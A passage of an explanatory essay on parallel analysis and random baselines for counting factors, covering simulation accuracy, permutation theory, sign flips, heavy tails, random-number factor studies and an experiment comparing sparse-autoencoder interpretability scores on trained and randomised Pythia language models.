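| Second | 1.49 | 1.92 | 65% |

Kaiser's rule would keep both components, but parallel analysis keeps only the first. The second eigenvalue is 1.49, and shuffling data from nine models on six benchmarks usually produces a larger second eigenvalue.

The second comparison has the flaw that Harshman and Reddon described. The first component accounts for 3.73 of the 6 units of variance, leaving 2.27 for the other five. The second accounts for a large share of that remainder, about two-thirds. The shuffled tables contain no general factor, so more variance is left for their second components. With Krakauer's figures, the formula for the empirical Kaiser criterion gives a second threshold of 1.50, almost exactly the observed value. The 65 per cent is therefore much weaker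 evidence against a second factor than it appears, and nine models are too few to settle the question. Krakauer, who finds other signs of a second dimension among recent models, calls it suggestive and says that it needs more data.

Programming is one candidate for a second dimension. HumanEval has a weight of 0.20 in the first component, compared with 0.44 to 0.47 for MMLU, MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA Diamond. The first component accounts for about 15 per cent of the variance in HumanEval scores (the squared weight multiplied by the eigenvalue).

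The first factor easily exceeds what random data produces, but this comparison rules out only chance as its explanation. Newer models tend to do better on every benchmark, which would make the benchmarks correlate even if the abilities they measure had nothing else in common. Krakauer tested this by subtracting a linear time trend from each of five benchmarks, using scores from 19 models. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, which was still more than shuffled data produced.

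### How often the method is right

To measure accuracy, researchers simulate data with a known number of factors and count how often each method finds that number. William Zwick and Wayne Velicer ran the best-known comparison in 1986. They drew 480 samples from 48 population correlation matrices, five at each of two sample sizes per matrix. Wilson and Cooper (2008) report in *Finding the magic number* that the most accurate methods were parallel analysis, which was right 92 per cent of the time, and Velicer's own minimum average partial method (MAP), which was right 84 per cent of the time. Kaiser's rule was right 22 per cent of the time.

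MAP uses no random data. The analyst removes the first *m* components from the *p* variables and computes the correlations that remain between them, *r*ᵢⱼ.ₘ. The average of their squares is

$$\text{MAP}_m = \frac{1}{p(p-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} r_{ij\cdot m}^2.$$

Removing a component that several variables share lowers this average, while removing one that belongs mostly to a single variable tends to raise it again. The analyst therefore keeps the number of components at which the average is lowest.

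Later simulations mostly confirmed this ranking. Eaton (1991), in *Determining the Number of Principal Components*, found both methods extremely accurate. Accuracy depended most on the size of the loadings and the number of variables per component. *Impact of different conditions on accuracy of five rules for principal components* covers 138,000 simulations in 690 combinations of conditions. Horn's method performed well in most combinations, MAP did best with few people and many variables, and Kaiser's rule did worst.

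Braeken and van Assen's simulations, which used the 95th percentile as the threshold, show where parallel analysis works and where it fails. With a single factor and an acceptable scale, it was right in at least 97.5 per cent of datasets in every condition. With several uncorrelated factors, it was right in an average of 99 per cent of datasets in the conditions where they expected their own criterion to work.

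Parallel analysis did worse when a factor was weak. In one condition, 81 items each loaded on a single factor at only 0.135. The method detected the factor in 48 per cent of samples of 100 people and in 79 per cent of samples of 500.

Correlated factors caused more serious failures. When the factors were correlated and the scales acceptable, parallel analysis had an average success rate of 83 per cent, but in 18 of the 407 conditions it never found the right number of factors. One of these conditions had 16 items per factor, a reliability of 0.9 and 250 people, which most researchers would consider good data, but its five factors correlated at 0.8.

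With three to five items per factor, even Kaiser's original rule did better than parallel analysis. In the 499 conditions where Braeken and van Assen expected their criterion to work, Kaiser's rule was right 89 per cent of the time on average, and parallel analysis 83 per cent. Kaiser's cut-off of 1 is lower than the first few random eigenvalues, so his rule keeps small but real factors that parallel analysis rejects. The same low cut-off makes Kaiser's rule do so badly when the factors are uncorrelated or absent.

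The lowest figures come from *Minimum average partial correlation and parallel analysis* (Caron, 2018). Caron simulated nine variables with three components, using five patterns of correlation within the components, three levels of correlation between them and samples of 16 to 512 people, with 1,000 datasets for each combination. MAP was right in 62 per cent of cases. Parallel analysis was right in 41 per cent of the cases where MAP was right, and MAP was right in 89 per cent of the cases where parallel analysis was right. These figures imply that parallel analysis was right only about 29 per cent of the time. Caron used Horn's original version with the average, so the stricter threshold does not explain the low figure.

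In some of these conditions, collecting more data lowered the success rate. This can happen when a component's population eigenvalue is below 1. In one of Caron's patterns, the variables correlate at 0.7 within the first group, 0.5 within the second, 0.3 within the third and 0.3 between groups, which gives the third component a population eigenvalue of 0.85. In a small sample, chance may lift it above the random threshold, but in a large sample it settles near 0.85, below the threshold, which settles near 1.

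Green and colleagues had found the same decline with sample size and called such results difficult to understand. Braeken and van Assen explained it by calculating the population eigenvalues, which were either below 1 or barely above it. They added that when a factor's population eigenvalue is exactly 1, parallel analysis with the 95th percentile detects the factor only about 5 per cent of the time.

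Success rates of 92 and 29 per cent are compatible because they describe different data. Zwick and Velicer's components were uncorrelated, while Caron chose hard-to-detect structures and included samples as small as 16. Researchers can't assume that either rate holds for a new dataset without checking that the dataset resembles the simulated ones. Braeken and van Assen recommend that researchers simulate the structures they expect before collecting data, to find out how large a sample they need.

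When parallel analysis erred in Caron's study, it nearly always kept too few components. Caron therefore concludes that the components it keeps are likely to be real. A component it rejects may still be real, especially if it correlates with a stronger one.

### Large samples

With 20 variables and a million cases, the upper limit for noise eigenvalues is 1.009, so the component version of parallel analysis becomes almost identical to Kaiser's rule. In the common-factor version, the thresholds shrink towards 0, and any tiny correlation left unexplained by the main factors can produce a factor that passes. Real data contain many such correlations, including those between near-duplicate items, and few researchers would count each one as a factor.

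Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example from software engineering in *Teaching Software Metrology*. They applied 21 measures, including the number of lines of code and methods, to about 1,000 classes (the building blocks of an object-oriented program) in the source code of Apache Maven. From theory they expected six factors: size, cohesion (how far the parts of a class belong together), two kinds of coupling between classes and two kinds of inheritance. Kaiser's rule gave five factors, and a plot of the eigenvalues suggested anything from two to seven. Parallel analysis gave 21, as many as there were measures.

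Ralph and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dataset. Its size does lower the thresholds, but 1,000 classes is not many for 21 variables. Their output suggests that the common-factor version of parallel analysis is a more important cause.

| Rank | Observed eigenvalue | Random average | Adjusted eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.778 | 0.266 | 5.512 |
| 6 | 1.017 | 0.114 | 0.902 |
| 8 | 0.271 | 0.070 | 0.201 |
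| 14 | −0.0003 | −0.046 | 0.046 |
| 21 | −0.178 | −0.201 | 0.024 |

Eight of the 21 accepted factors have negative eigenvalues. No factor can explain a negative amount of variance, so these eight can't be real. They passed only because the random eigenvalues of the same rank were even lower.

In the common-factor version, the eigenvalues add up to the total of the estimated communalities, which is about 17.5 for the real data and 0.4 for the random data. With so much more variance in the real data, its eigenvalues stayed above the random ones at every rank. This could not have happened in the component version, where the real and random eigenvalues both add up to 21.

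The five factors from Kaiser's rule are also doubtful. Kaiser's cut-off of 1 applies to the ordinary correlation matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal. Ralph and colleagues applied it to a list of eigenvalues that includes negative values, so that list also came from a matrix with communalities on the diagonal. Restoring the 1s can't lower any eigenvalue, and six in the table's full list already exceed 1, so Kaiser's rule would keep at least six components.

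A rough calculation suggests that the component version of parallel analysis would also keep about six. The communalities leave 3.5 of the 21 units of variance unexplained, an average of 0.17 per measure. Adding 0.17 to the sixth and seventh eigenvalues gives about 1.19 and 0.94. Random data of this size would give roughly 1.1 for both. The true values depend on how the unexplained variance is spread across the measures.

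Ralph and colleagues first tried seven factors, which explained 84 per cent of the variance. One factor had only two measures, and they required at least three, so they went back to the six factors predicted from theory. They then removed three measures that fitted badly, and the six factors explained 87 per cent of the variance in the remaining measures.

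## What does shuffling the data destroy, and when does a shuffled baseline mislead?

The most widely used version of parallel analysis shuffles the values within each column of the real data, independently of the other columns, whereas Horn drew new random numbers. Each column keeps all its values, and therefore its mean, variance and entire distribution. Any correlation left between two columns is due to chance. *Remarks on Parallel Analysis* (Buja and Eyuboglu, 1992) examines the method as a permutation test of this kind and finds both advantages and limitations.

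### Four children, two tests

Suppose that four children take a reading test and an arithmetic test. Each shuffle hands the same four arithmetic marks to different children.

| | Reading | Arithmetic | One shuffle | Another shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Child B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Child C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Child D | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation with reading | | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
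| Largest eigenvalue | | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 |

When two variables correlate at *r*, their correlation matrix has eigenvalues 1 + |*r*| and 1 − |*r*|, so the real marks give a largest eigenvalue of 1.8. Four marks have only 24 possible orders, so we can list them all. Across these orders, the correlations average 0, but their absolute values average 0.5, so the largest eigenvalue averages 1.5. Horn's original rule would keep the component because 1.8 exceeds this average.

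The 95th percentile gives a different answer. Eight of the 24 orders produce an eigenvalue of 1.8 or more, so a third of them match or exceed the real data. Two of the orders produce an eigenvalue of 2, the highest possible, which makes 2 the 95th percentile. No result can exceed that, so with four children, even identical marks on both tests would not count as evidence of a factor.

The columns have to move separately. Reordering whole rows would keep each child's two marks together and leave the correlation at 0.8.

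### How a factor turns into noise

Parallel analysis had worked well in simulations but had almost no mathematical justification until *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2019) showed when the permutation version succeeds. Dobriban writes the data table as *X* = *S* + *N*, where *S* is the contribution of the factors and *N* is noise.

With a single factor, each entry of *S* is a person's factor value multiplied by a variable's loading. Every column of *S* is then the same list of factor values multiplied by its variable's loading, so the columns rise and fall together and a single component captures all their variance.

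Shuffling keeps every entry of *S*, so the sum of the squared entries stays the same, but the columns no longer move together. The variance that lay along one direction spreads over many, as it does in noise. Let θ be the strength of the factor, measured as the square root of the variance it adds along its own direction. In a table of *n* people and *p* variables, the shuffled factor has a strength in any one direction of at most about

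$$\theta\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\right).$$

For 500 people and 300 variables, this is a tenth of the original strength, or about 1 per cent of the variance.

The noise, by contrast, looks the same after shuffling, provided that the noise values in a column could equally well have come in any order. The largest eigenvalue of the shuffled table is therefore close to that of the noise, which nobody can observe directly. Dobriban calls a factor perceptible if its eigenvalue in the data is clearly above that level. If the table meets the conditions, the probability that parallel analysis selects all the perceptible factors and none that are clearly below the noise approaches 1 as the table grows.

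Some structure survives shuffling because reordering a column doesn't change its mean or variance. A large constant shared by everyone's scores remains in the column means, so analysts subtract those first. A factor that affects only one variable remains in that column's variance. Dobriban's proof therefore requires each factor to load on more than a few variables, though in a simulation with 300 variables, loadings on six were enough for a factor of moderate strength.

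The proof also requires many variables. In another simulation, the method made almost no errors with 1,000 variables or with ten, but it was unreliable with three. A factor spread over only three variables adds a lot to the variance of each. The shuffled columns keep that extra variance, so the baseline is too high and the method tends to miss factors.

### The detection threshold

How strong a factor has to be depends on γ, the number of variables divided by the number of people. Suppose that the noise has a variance of 1 in every variable, so that without factors every population eigenvalue would be 1. A factor with population eigenvalue ℓ rises above the noise in a large table only if

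$$\ell > 1 + \sqrt{\gamma}.$$

Above this threshold, its eigenvalue in the sample settles near

$$\ell\left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{\ell - 1}\right).$$

Below the threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue stays at (1 + √γ)², the upper limit for pure noise. Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché discovered this abrupt change in a special case in 2005. Dobriban proved that parallel analysis selects the factors above the threshold.

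With 20 variables, the threshold is about 1.32 for 200 people and 1.10 for 2,000 people.

| Population eigenvalue | Appears near, with 200 people | Appears near, with 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.73 (lost in noise) | 1.26 |
| 1.5 | 1.80 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 2.02 |
| Upper limit for pure noise | 1.73 | 1.21 |

A factor with a population eigenvalue of 2 is easy to see in either sample, although its eigenvalue looks 10 per cent too large with 200 people. If the factor affects all 20 variables equally, its correlation with each is only about 0.22. A factor that correlates with every variable at less than about 0.12 would be invisible with 200 people. Lowering the cut-off would not recover it, because its component would point in more or less the wrong direction.

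Parallel analysis can select an undetectable factor by chance, because the factor's sample eigenvalue falls among the largest eigenvalues of the shuffled tables. Dobriban compared each simulated dataset with a single shuffle, and the method sometimes selected a factor even when the signal was close to zero. Using a high percentile over many shuffles as the threshold makes this rarer. As another safeguard, Dobriban and Owen (2019) suggest in *Deterministic parallel analysis* requiring a factor to be at least 1.05 times as large as noise would produce. They think such borderline cases may explain why some earlier studies found that parallel analysis kept too many factors more often than too few. In Zwick and Velicer's simulations, about 65 per cent of its errors were overestimates.

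### What a shuffle assumes

A permutation test can reject only the hypothesis that its shuffle enforces. Shuffling each column separately enforces both that the columns are unrelated and that every order of the values within a column is equally likely. An eigenvalue far above the shuffled ones is evidence that at least one of these is false. The same result can occur when measurements are noisier for some people than for others, or when people resemble their neighbours in the table, so the analyst can't conclude from it alone that the columns are related through a factor.

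A result below the baseline is also ambiguous, because a strong factor can raise the baseline above a weaker one. Shuffling makes the columns unrelated but keeps each column's variance, including the part that came from the factors.

### Shadowing and deflation

Suppose again that there are 20 variables and 200 people, with noise of variance 1, but with two factors. The weaker factor has a population eigenvalue of 2 and appears near 2.2, as before. The stronger one adds 12 units of variance, spread evenly over the variables. Each variable then has a variance of 1 from noise, 0.6 from the stronger factor and 0.05 from the weaker one. After shuffling, all 1.65 units look like noise, so the upper limit for noise rises from 1.73 to 2.86. The weaker factor still appears near 2.2, which is now well below the baseline. Dobriban calls this shadowing. Harshman and Reddon pointed out the same problem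 for correlation matrices in 1983.

Dobriban's approximation implies that parallel analysis may miss a factor whose share of the factors' combined strength falls below about 1/√*n* + 1/√*p*. A simulation with 500 people, 300 variables and two factors roughly confirmed this. Parallel analysis found both factors until the stronger was about four times as strong as the weaker. By the time it was about six times as strong (about 34 times the variance), the method consistently found only one.

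Giant factors are common in practice. Dobriban and Owen mention stock returns, many of which move together, and school tests, which often share a large factor of overall ability. Researchers usually know about these factors already and are looking for the smaller ones.

Dobriban and Owen address shadowing with deflation: after accepting a factor, the analyst subtracts its estimated contribution from the data and uses what remains for the next comparison. In the example with 20 variables, removing the stronger factor would lower each variable's variance to about 1.05 and the noise limit to about 1.82, so the weaker factor would exceed the limit. Dobriban and Owen also replace shuffling with deterministic parallel analysis, which computes the upper limit for noise directly from the column variances, using a generalised form of the Marchenko–Pastur law. This method gives the same answer every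 time, and in their tests it ran 10 to 15 times faster than 20 shuffles. Without deflation, shadowing affects it just as it affects the shuffled version.

Deflation has its own risk, because each accepted factor lowers the threshold for the next, which can let in another factor and lower the threshold again. Dobriban and Owen therefore also tried a stricter version, which accepts a factor only if subtracting its estimate would bring the data closer to the true noise. They applied all four methods to genetic data from 1,043 people in 51 populations, with 9,730 positions on chromosome 22 as the variables.

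| Method | Baseline | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | 20 shuffled tables, compared rank by rank | 212 |
| Deterministic | Computed upper limit for noise | 122 |
| Deterministic with deflation | Limit recomputed after each factor | 1,042 |
| Deflation, stricter version | Only factors that can be estimated well | 4 |

After centring, the table can contain at most 1,042 components, so plain deflation kept all of them. Dobriban and Owen attribute this to the sampling. People from one population are genetically similar, and populations cluster within regions and regions within continents, so the rows are not independent draws from one distribution. What remained after each subtraction never looked like the noise that the theory describes, so the procedure continued through every component. The stricter version, if anything, kept too few, since plots show clusters in at least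 the first eight components.

### Unequal noise and sign flips

Noise levels often vary between observations, which can make a shuffled baseline too low. Suppose we have 500 observations of 800 unrelated variables, with noise variance 0.1 in half of the observations and 0.9 in the other half. Shuffling each column separately mixes the two halves, so every entry in the shuffled table has an average variance of 0.5. By the Marchenko–Pastur formula, the largest eigenvalue of the shuffled table is then about 2.6. In the real table, the 250 noisy observations alone produce an eigenvalue of about 3.5. Because this exceeds the shuffled baseline, parallel analysis finds factors where there are none.

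Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020) use these same variances to illustrate the problem in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*. They prove that shuffled noise in large tables behaves like noise with the averaged variances. Another of their examples has one real component and uneven noise, and the shuffled baseline led to a count of eleven components.

Random sign flips can replace the shuffle. After centring the data, the analyst multiplies each entry by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Every entry keeps its place and its size, so the noisier observations stay noisier than the rest. The flips destroy the pattern of signs that a factor produces, in which people who are above average on one variable tend to be above average on related ones.

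For the four children, multiplying each child's deviations from the two test averages gives 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 2.25, which add up to 4. Sign flips keep the sizes of these products but make each one positive or negative at random, so child D, whose marks are furthest from average, contributes either 2.25 or −2.25 in every flipped table. A shuffle would instead pair D's reading mark with another child's arithmetic mark, which would change the size of the product.

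Sign flipping assumes that the noise is independent from entry to entry and symmetric around zero, meaning that a value and its negative are equally likely. Under these conditions, the chance of finding a factor in pure noise has an exact upper bound at any sample size. For example, the chance is at most 5 per cent if an analyst makes 19 flipped tables and requires the real eigenvalue to exceed its counterpart in every one. In large tables, the method also tolerates many kinds of asymmetric noise. Strong factors can still shadow weaker ones, because a strong factor with random signs adds to the noise.

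Hong and colleagues also analysed the light of 5,000 quasars at 1,081 wavelengths, where the measurement error varies both between quasars and between wavelengths. When they compared each real eigenvalue with the random one of the same rank, shuffling kept 133 components and sign flips kept 4. Under a stricter test, which keeps only components whose eigenvalues exceed the largest random one, shuffling kept 1, probably because of shadowing, and sign flips kept 2. Nobody knows the true number, but 133 is hard to believe because the plot of the eigenvalues shows two large components and two smaller ones that rise slightly above the rest.

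### Dependent observations

Suppose a table of 200 rows and 20 unrelated variables contains only 100 different people, each entered twice. The duplicates add no information, so the largest noise eigenvalue averages about 1.9, as it would for 100 people. Shuffling each column separately breaks up the duplicate rows and produces a baseline for 200 independent people, with an upper limit of 1.73. Parallel analysis would therefore usually report a factor, even though the variables are unrelated.

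Partial dependence between samples has the same effect in a milder form. Siblings, measurements on successive days and activations from successive tokens of a text all carry less information than the same number of independent samples. A shuffle that breaks this dependence gives a baseline that is too low.

Block permutation keeps the links between dependent values by moving those values together. With the duplicated people, the analyst would move each pair as a unit. With measurements over time, the analyst cuts each column into stretches and reorders them separately for each column. The stretches have to be long enough that each is nearly independent of the next, but short enough to leave many possible orders. For time series whose statistical behaviour stays constant, Dobriban also mentions converting the series into frequency components, which are nearly uncorrelated, and shuffling those.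 The theory does not yet cover this case because the components are only approximately independent.

Blocks can also group variables, such as neighbouring positions on a chromosome. These positions tend to be inherited together, so they correlate even in a population with no larger structure. Shuffling the people separately for each block, but using the same order for every position within a block, keeps these local correlations and removes the ones between distant blocks. Zhou, Marron and Wright used block permutation in 2017 to test eigenvalues in genetic association studies.

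The same idea works with sign flips. Hong and colleagues simulated 500 observations of 300 variables with one real component and gradually increased the dependence of the noise within blocks of 25 observations by 15 variables. Only flipping each block as a whole gave the correct number of components at every level of dependence. Ordinary sign flips, shuffling and the other methods they tested all eventually found too many. Estimating the dependence and removing it beforehand helped the other methods only to a limited extent. The analyst knew where the blocks were in these simulations, but would have to estimate them in real data.

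### Heavy tails

Some variables take extreme values far more often than a normal distribution would. Suppose one of the 200 entries in a column is 50, while the rest have a variance of about 1. That entry adds 50²/200 = 12.5 to the column's variance. If the analyst does not rescale the columns, the largest eigenvalue is at least 12.5 in both the real table and every shuffled one, because shuffling only moves the extreme value to another row. The largest real and shuffled eigenvalues are then nearly equal. If the real one falls short, the analyst stops at this first comparison and never tests a genuine factor with an eigenvalue of 5.

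In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, Jha (2026) proposes first replacing each value with its rank in its column. The entry of 50 becomes 200, one more than the next-highest rank. The analyst then shuffles the ranks and compares eigenvalues as usual.

Jha tested this rank version on simulated data with 2,000 observations and 400 variables. The heavy-tailed noise came from Student's *t* distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. The percentages below show how often the methods found the right number of factors in datasets generated from a factor model.

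| Factors | Loadings | Noise | Ranks | Ordinary shuffle | Deterministic | Deterministic with deflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | All 1 | Normal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | All 1 | Heavy-tailed | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | All 20 | Heavy-tailed | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | Mixed, 1 and 6 | Normal | 100 | 0 | 99 | 92 |
| 12 | Mixed, 1 and 6 | Heavy-tailed | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | Mixed, 1 and 6 | Normal | 0 | 0 | 86 | 52 |

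The ordinary shuffle failed under heavy tails when the factors were weak but not when they were strong. The rank version did well with 12 factors under every condition. But with 24 factors of mixed strength, it failed completely on normal noise, while the deterministic method was right 86 per cent of the time. Jha's theory applies only to continuous data, and it guarantees success only if the number of factors grows more slowly than the cube root of the number of observations, which is about 12.6 here.

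Sign flips almost never found the right number of components in Jha's simulations, even with normal noise and equal loadings. Hong and colleagues had found that sign flips worked very well with normal noise and a single component, so the poor results may be partly due to how Jha set up the comparison.

The rank version also gave plausible results on 116 monthly series about the American economy, from January 1959 to August 2025. It found seven factors, as did the ordinary shuffle, and an earlier analysis of similar data had found eight. The deterministic method returned 50, the maximum allowed. But the agreement on seven is weak support for either kind of shuffle, because economic conditions in one month resemble those in the next, and shuffling either the values or their ranks removes that similarity. Both baselines may therefore be too low, and some of the seven factors may reflect only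 the slow movement of the series over time.

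## Can random data and random networks yield features that look meaningful?

Factors and latents that beat shuffled data still have to be interpreted. Researchers often treat a sensible interpretation as evidence in itself that a factor is not an accident, because the variables that load on it belong together. In the 1960s, psychologists tested this reasoning by interpreting factors of random numbers. Interpretability researchers have since run a similar test on networks with random weights.

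### Nine factors from a table of random numbers

In *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, Armstrong and Soelberg (1968) describe what looks like an ordinary study in which 50 employees rate their supervisors on 20 traits. They extracted the principal components and kept those with eigenvalues above 1, as Kaiser recommended. They then rotated them, re-expressing the same components so that each has a few large loadings and many small ones. The resulting nine factors explained 71 per cent of the variance and were easy to name. Five of them were as follows.

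| Name | Traits with loadings above 0.5 in size |
|---|---|
| Fascism | Sensitive (−0.72), democratic (−0.72), responsible (0.69) |
| Social distance | Formal (0.84), fair (−0.65), humble (−0.54) |
| Docility | Patient (0.69), shallow (0.59), aggressive (−0.53) |
| Social leadership | Warm (0.72), active (0.71), enthusiastic (0.64), ambitious (0.55) |
| Sincerity | Sincere (−0.85) |

Armstrong and Soelberg took the ratings of their imaginary employees from a table of random numbers published by the RAND Corporation. They assigned the trait names before the analysis and ran it only once, so they did not pick the most convincing of many attempts. They could still recall published studies that supported the resulting factors.

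These results are typical of noise. For 20 unrelated variables and 50 raters, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that about 43 per cent of the eigenvalues, or eight or nine factors, will exceed 1. Together, these factors account for 70 per cent of the variance. Parallel analysis with a 95th-percentile threshold would probably have kept none of them.

The factors were easy to name because an analyst chooses each name after seeing the loadings, and here no name had to cover more than four traits. Three of the nine factors (sincerity, kindness and tactfulness) had only one trait with a loading above 0.5, so each was named after that trait. Armstrong and Soelberg named the factors themselves and knew that the data were random, so they showed that a plausible interpretation was available, but did not show that other researchers would have believed it.

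They also surveyed 46 applied studies in six journals to see whether researchers were guarding against this mistake. Thirty of the studies gave no measure of reliability, and 21 of those gave no measure of validity either. Several of the 46 studies reported results no more impressive than those from the random numbers.

Armstrong and Soelberg recommend three checks. The researcher can split the sample in two and see whether both halves give the same factors, write down the expected structure before the analysis, or factor random data of the same size for comparison. The last check is close to parallel analysis, which Horn published three years earlier and they do not cite. But they would compare more than eigenvalues, including the average size of the largest loadings on each factor.

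### Rotating towards a theory

Writing down the expected structure protects a researcher only if the analysis can contradict it, and rotation can prevent that. Let *L* be the table of loadings, with one row per test and one column per factor. For any rotation matrix *Q*,

$$(LQ)(LQ)^\top = LL^\top,$$

so the rotated loadings imply exactly the same correlations between tests as the original ones. The data cannot favour one rotation over another, and the analyst has to choose on other grounds. In target rotation, the analyst writes the loadings that a theory predicts in a table *B* and looks for the transformation *T* that makes ‖*LT* − *B*‖² as small as possible. Psychologists call this a Procrustes rotation, after the bandit in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit the bed.

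Armstrong and Soelberg's random ratings illustrate how well an arbitrary theory can fit. Suppose a theory predicts random numbers for one factor's loadings on 20 tests. A single column of random loadings would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with these predictions, positive or negative. But target rotation can use any weighted sum of the nine columns, and the best sum accounts on average for 9/20 of the target's squared length, a cosine of about 0.67. With 20 factors for 20 tests, every target would fit perfectly. The fit is worse if the factors have to stay uncorrelated, because the columns can then be combined in fewer ways.

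Horn warned in 1967 that this freedom lets researchers make arbitrary theories fit. In 1973, he and John Knapp applied the objection to J. P. Guilford's theory of intelligence, the structure-of-intellect model. Guilford distinguished five mental operations, four kinds of content and six kinds of product, and combined them into 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 separate abilities. One of these, the "cognition of figural transformations", was tested by having people pick out the picture of a block after someone had turned it.

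Guilford's project ran about 40 factor analyses between 1949 and 1969. In the early ones, he rotated the factors by hand using graphs, which produced factors that were hard to interpret and replicate. He later rotated them towards the abilities that his theory predicted, using a method that Norman Cliff published in 1966. Horn and Knapp argued that the apparent support for the theory depended on this choice, because rotating towards a target made of random numbers would likewise produce support for an arbitrary theory. They concluded that the factor-analytic evidence for Guilford's model was no better than the evidence for its rivals. They wanted researchers to report how many predicted loadings appeared and how many large loadings appeared where the theory predicted none.

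A random theory can also serve as a baseline. In 1987, Khattab, Hocevar and Michael reanalysed 35 of Guilford's tests with confirmatory factor analysis, which fixes the predicted pattern of loadings before estimating their sizes. They compared Guilford's structure with a randomly generated structure, a single factor and no factors at all, and concluded that the eleven abilities they examined were distinguishable. Horn and Knapp's objection therefore applied to Guilford's method, and a stricter method supported at least some of the abilities he proposed.

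### An SAE on a random network

Unlike the supervisor study, auto-interpretability checks each description against new passages, so a description made up to fit accidental patterns should fail. Heap and colleagues asked whether passing this check also means that the network has learned something. Julius Adebayo and colleagues had done a similar test on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. They compared maps from trained and randomised networks.

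Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, in five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each model first replaces every token with a vector, called its embedding, and its layers then process these vectors. For each size, they compared five versions of the network.

| Version | Embeddings | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Layers redrawn | Learned | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
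| Everything redrawn | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Untrained | Initial random values | Initial random values |
| Control | New noise each time a token appears | Learned |

The second version keeps the trained embeddings, so words with related meanings can still have similar vectors. A latent in that network could therefore fire on a group of related words even though no layer had learned anything. The third and fourth versions rule this out.

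The SAEs took the residual stream as input, a running total to which every layer adds its output. They were TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per token and 64 latents per activation dimension, or 262,144 latents for the largest model. Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens of web text. The smallest models had an SAE at every layer, and the largest had one at every fourth layer.

Heap and colleagues then drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and scored them by a method called fuzzing. The language model (here Llama 3.1 70B) describes a latent and is then given further passages with some tokens marked. The latent fires on the marked tokens in some passages but not in others, and the model uses the description to judge which markings are correct. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a correct marking gets a higher rating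 than an incorrect one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

The experiment took about 435 hours on a single graphics processor. Each version of the largest model took 70 of those hours, so a random network is a practical baseline for models of this size.

### Similar scores with and without training

In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and randomised networks overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. The result was similar with an alternative score, for which the language model only has to classify passages by whether they contain a token that activates the latent.

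With 100 latents per SAE, the comparison could miss a small difference, but not a large one. Heap and colleagues publish detailed records for 16 randomly chosen latents from the trained 6.9B model, whose scores have a standard deviation of about 0.11. If that is typical, the difference between two averages of 100 latents has a standard error of roughly 0.016, so a gap of 0.03 in a single layer could easily go undetected.

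Heap and colleagues found much the same pattern when they repeated parts of the experiment with a billion training tokens, with five random seeds on the 70M model, and with SAEs from 16 to 128 times as wide as the activation on the 160M model.

Other results suggest that the auto-interpretability score is also insensitive to factors besides whether the model was trained. On the 1B model, SAEs with only two latents per dimension and four active per token reconstructed activations clearly worse than the standard ones but had similar auto-interpretability scores. SAEs trained on only a million tokens, a hundredth of the usual amount, scored slightly lower in the earliest layers and much lower only in later ones.

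The randomised networks were also closer to the trained network than to the control on the reconstruction measures. Networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained one more than the untrained network did, especially in the size of their SAEs' latent values. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because training changes the scale of the weights and redrawing preserves the new scale. Someone who used only the untrained network as a baseline might therefore mistake a change of scale for learned structure.

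Loss recovered is not a usable comparison here. A randomised network predicts text very badly with or without an SAE, so there is hardly any performance to recover.

In earlier work from 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that auto-interpretability scores did distinguish a trained transformer from a random one, but their transformers had only one layer. Heap and colleagues found a similar gap at the small end of their range, where randomised versions of the 70M model scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

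One possible reason is the size of the dictionary. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The SAEs for the 70M model have 32,768 latents, too few to give every token its own, while those for the 6.9B model have about five for every token in the vocabulary. But the width experiments on the 160M model count against this explanation, because the versions of the network ranked in the same order at every dictionary size tested, from 12,288 latents, well below the vocabulary size, to 98,304, well above it. Bricken and colleagues also trained their SAEs on the neurons inside the layer, where a token's embedding is less directly available than in the residual stream.

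### What the latents respond to

Some latents that Heap and colleagues publish from the 6.9B model show how a random network can score well. The table lists what activates each latent in its strongest examples.

| Network | Layer | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12 | "trainers", for tennis coaches, training simulators and sports shoes |
| Everything redrawn | 20 | "Stark", in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark |
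| Layers redrawn | 24 | "tasks", for online chores and for the work of mitochondria |
| Trained | 8 | "Development", in the names of economic development bodies |
| Trained | 28 | Part of the company name Procter & Gamble |

The latents from the random networks respond to a token regardless of its meaning. The untrained network can't distinguish "trainers" meaning sports shoes from "trainers" meaning tennis coaches, but it receives the same vector each time the word appears. A description that mentions the word is enough to predict where such a latent fires. The control removes this regularity, which is why its latents are so hard to describe.

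The gap between the trained network and the control is weak evidence of learning, because it could arise entirely from each word keeping the same vector, which also happens in random networks. Harshman and Reddon's objection to parallel analysis applies here too, because token identity is structure that nobody disputes, so a fair baseline has to include it.

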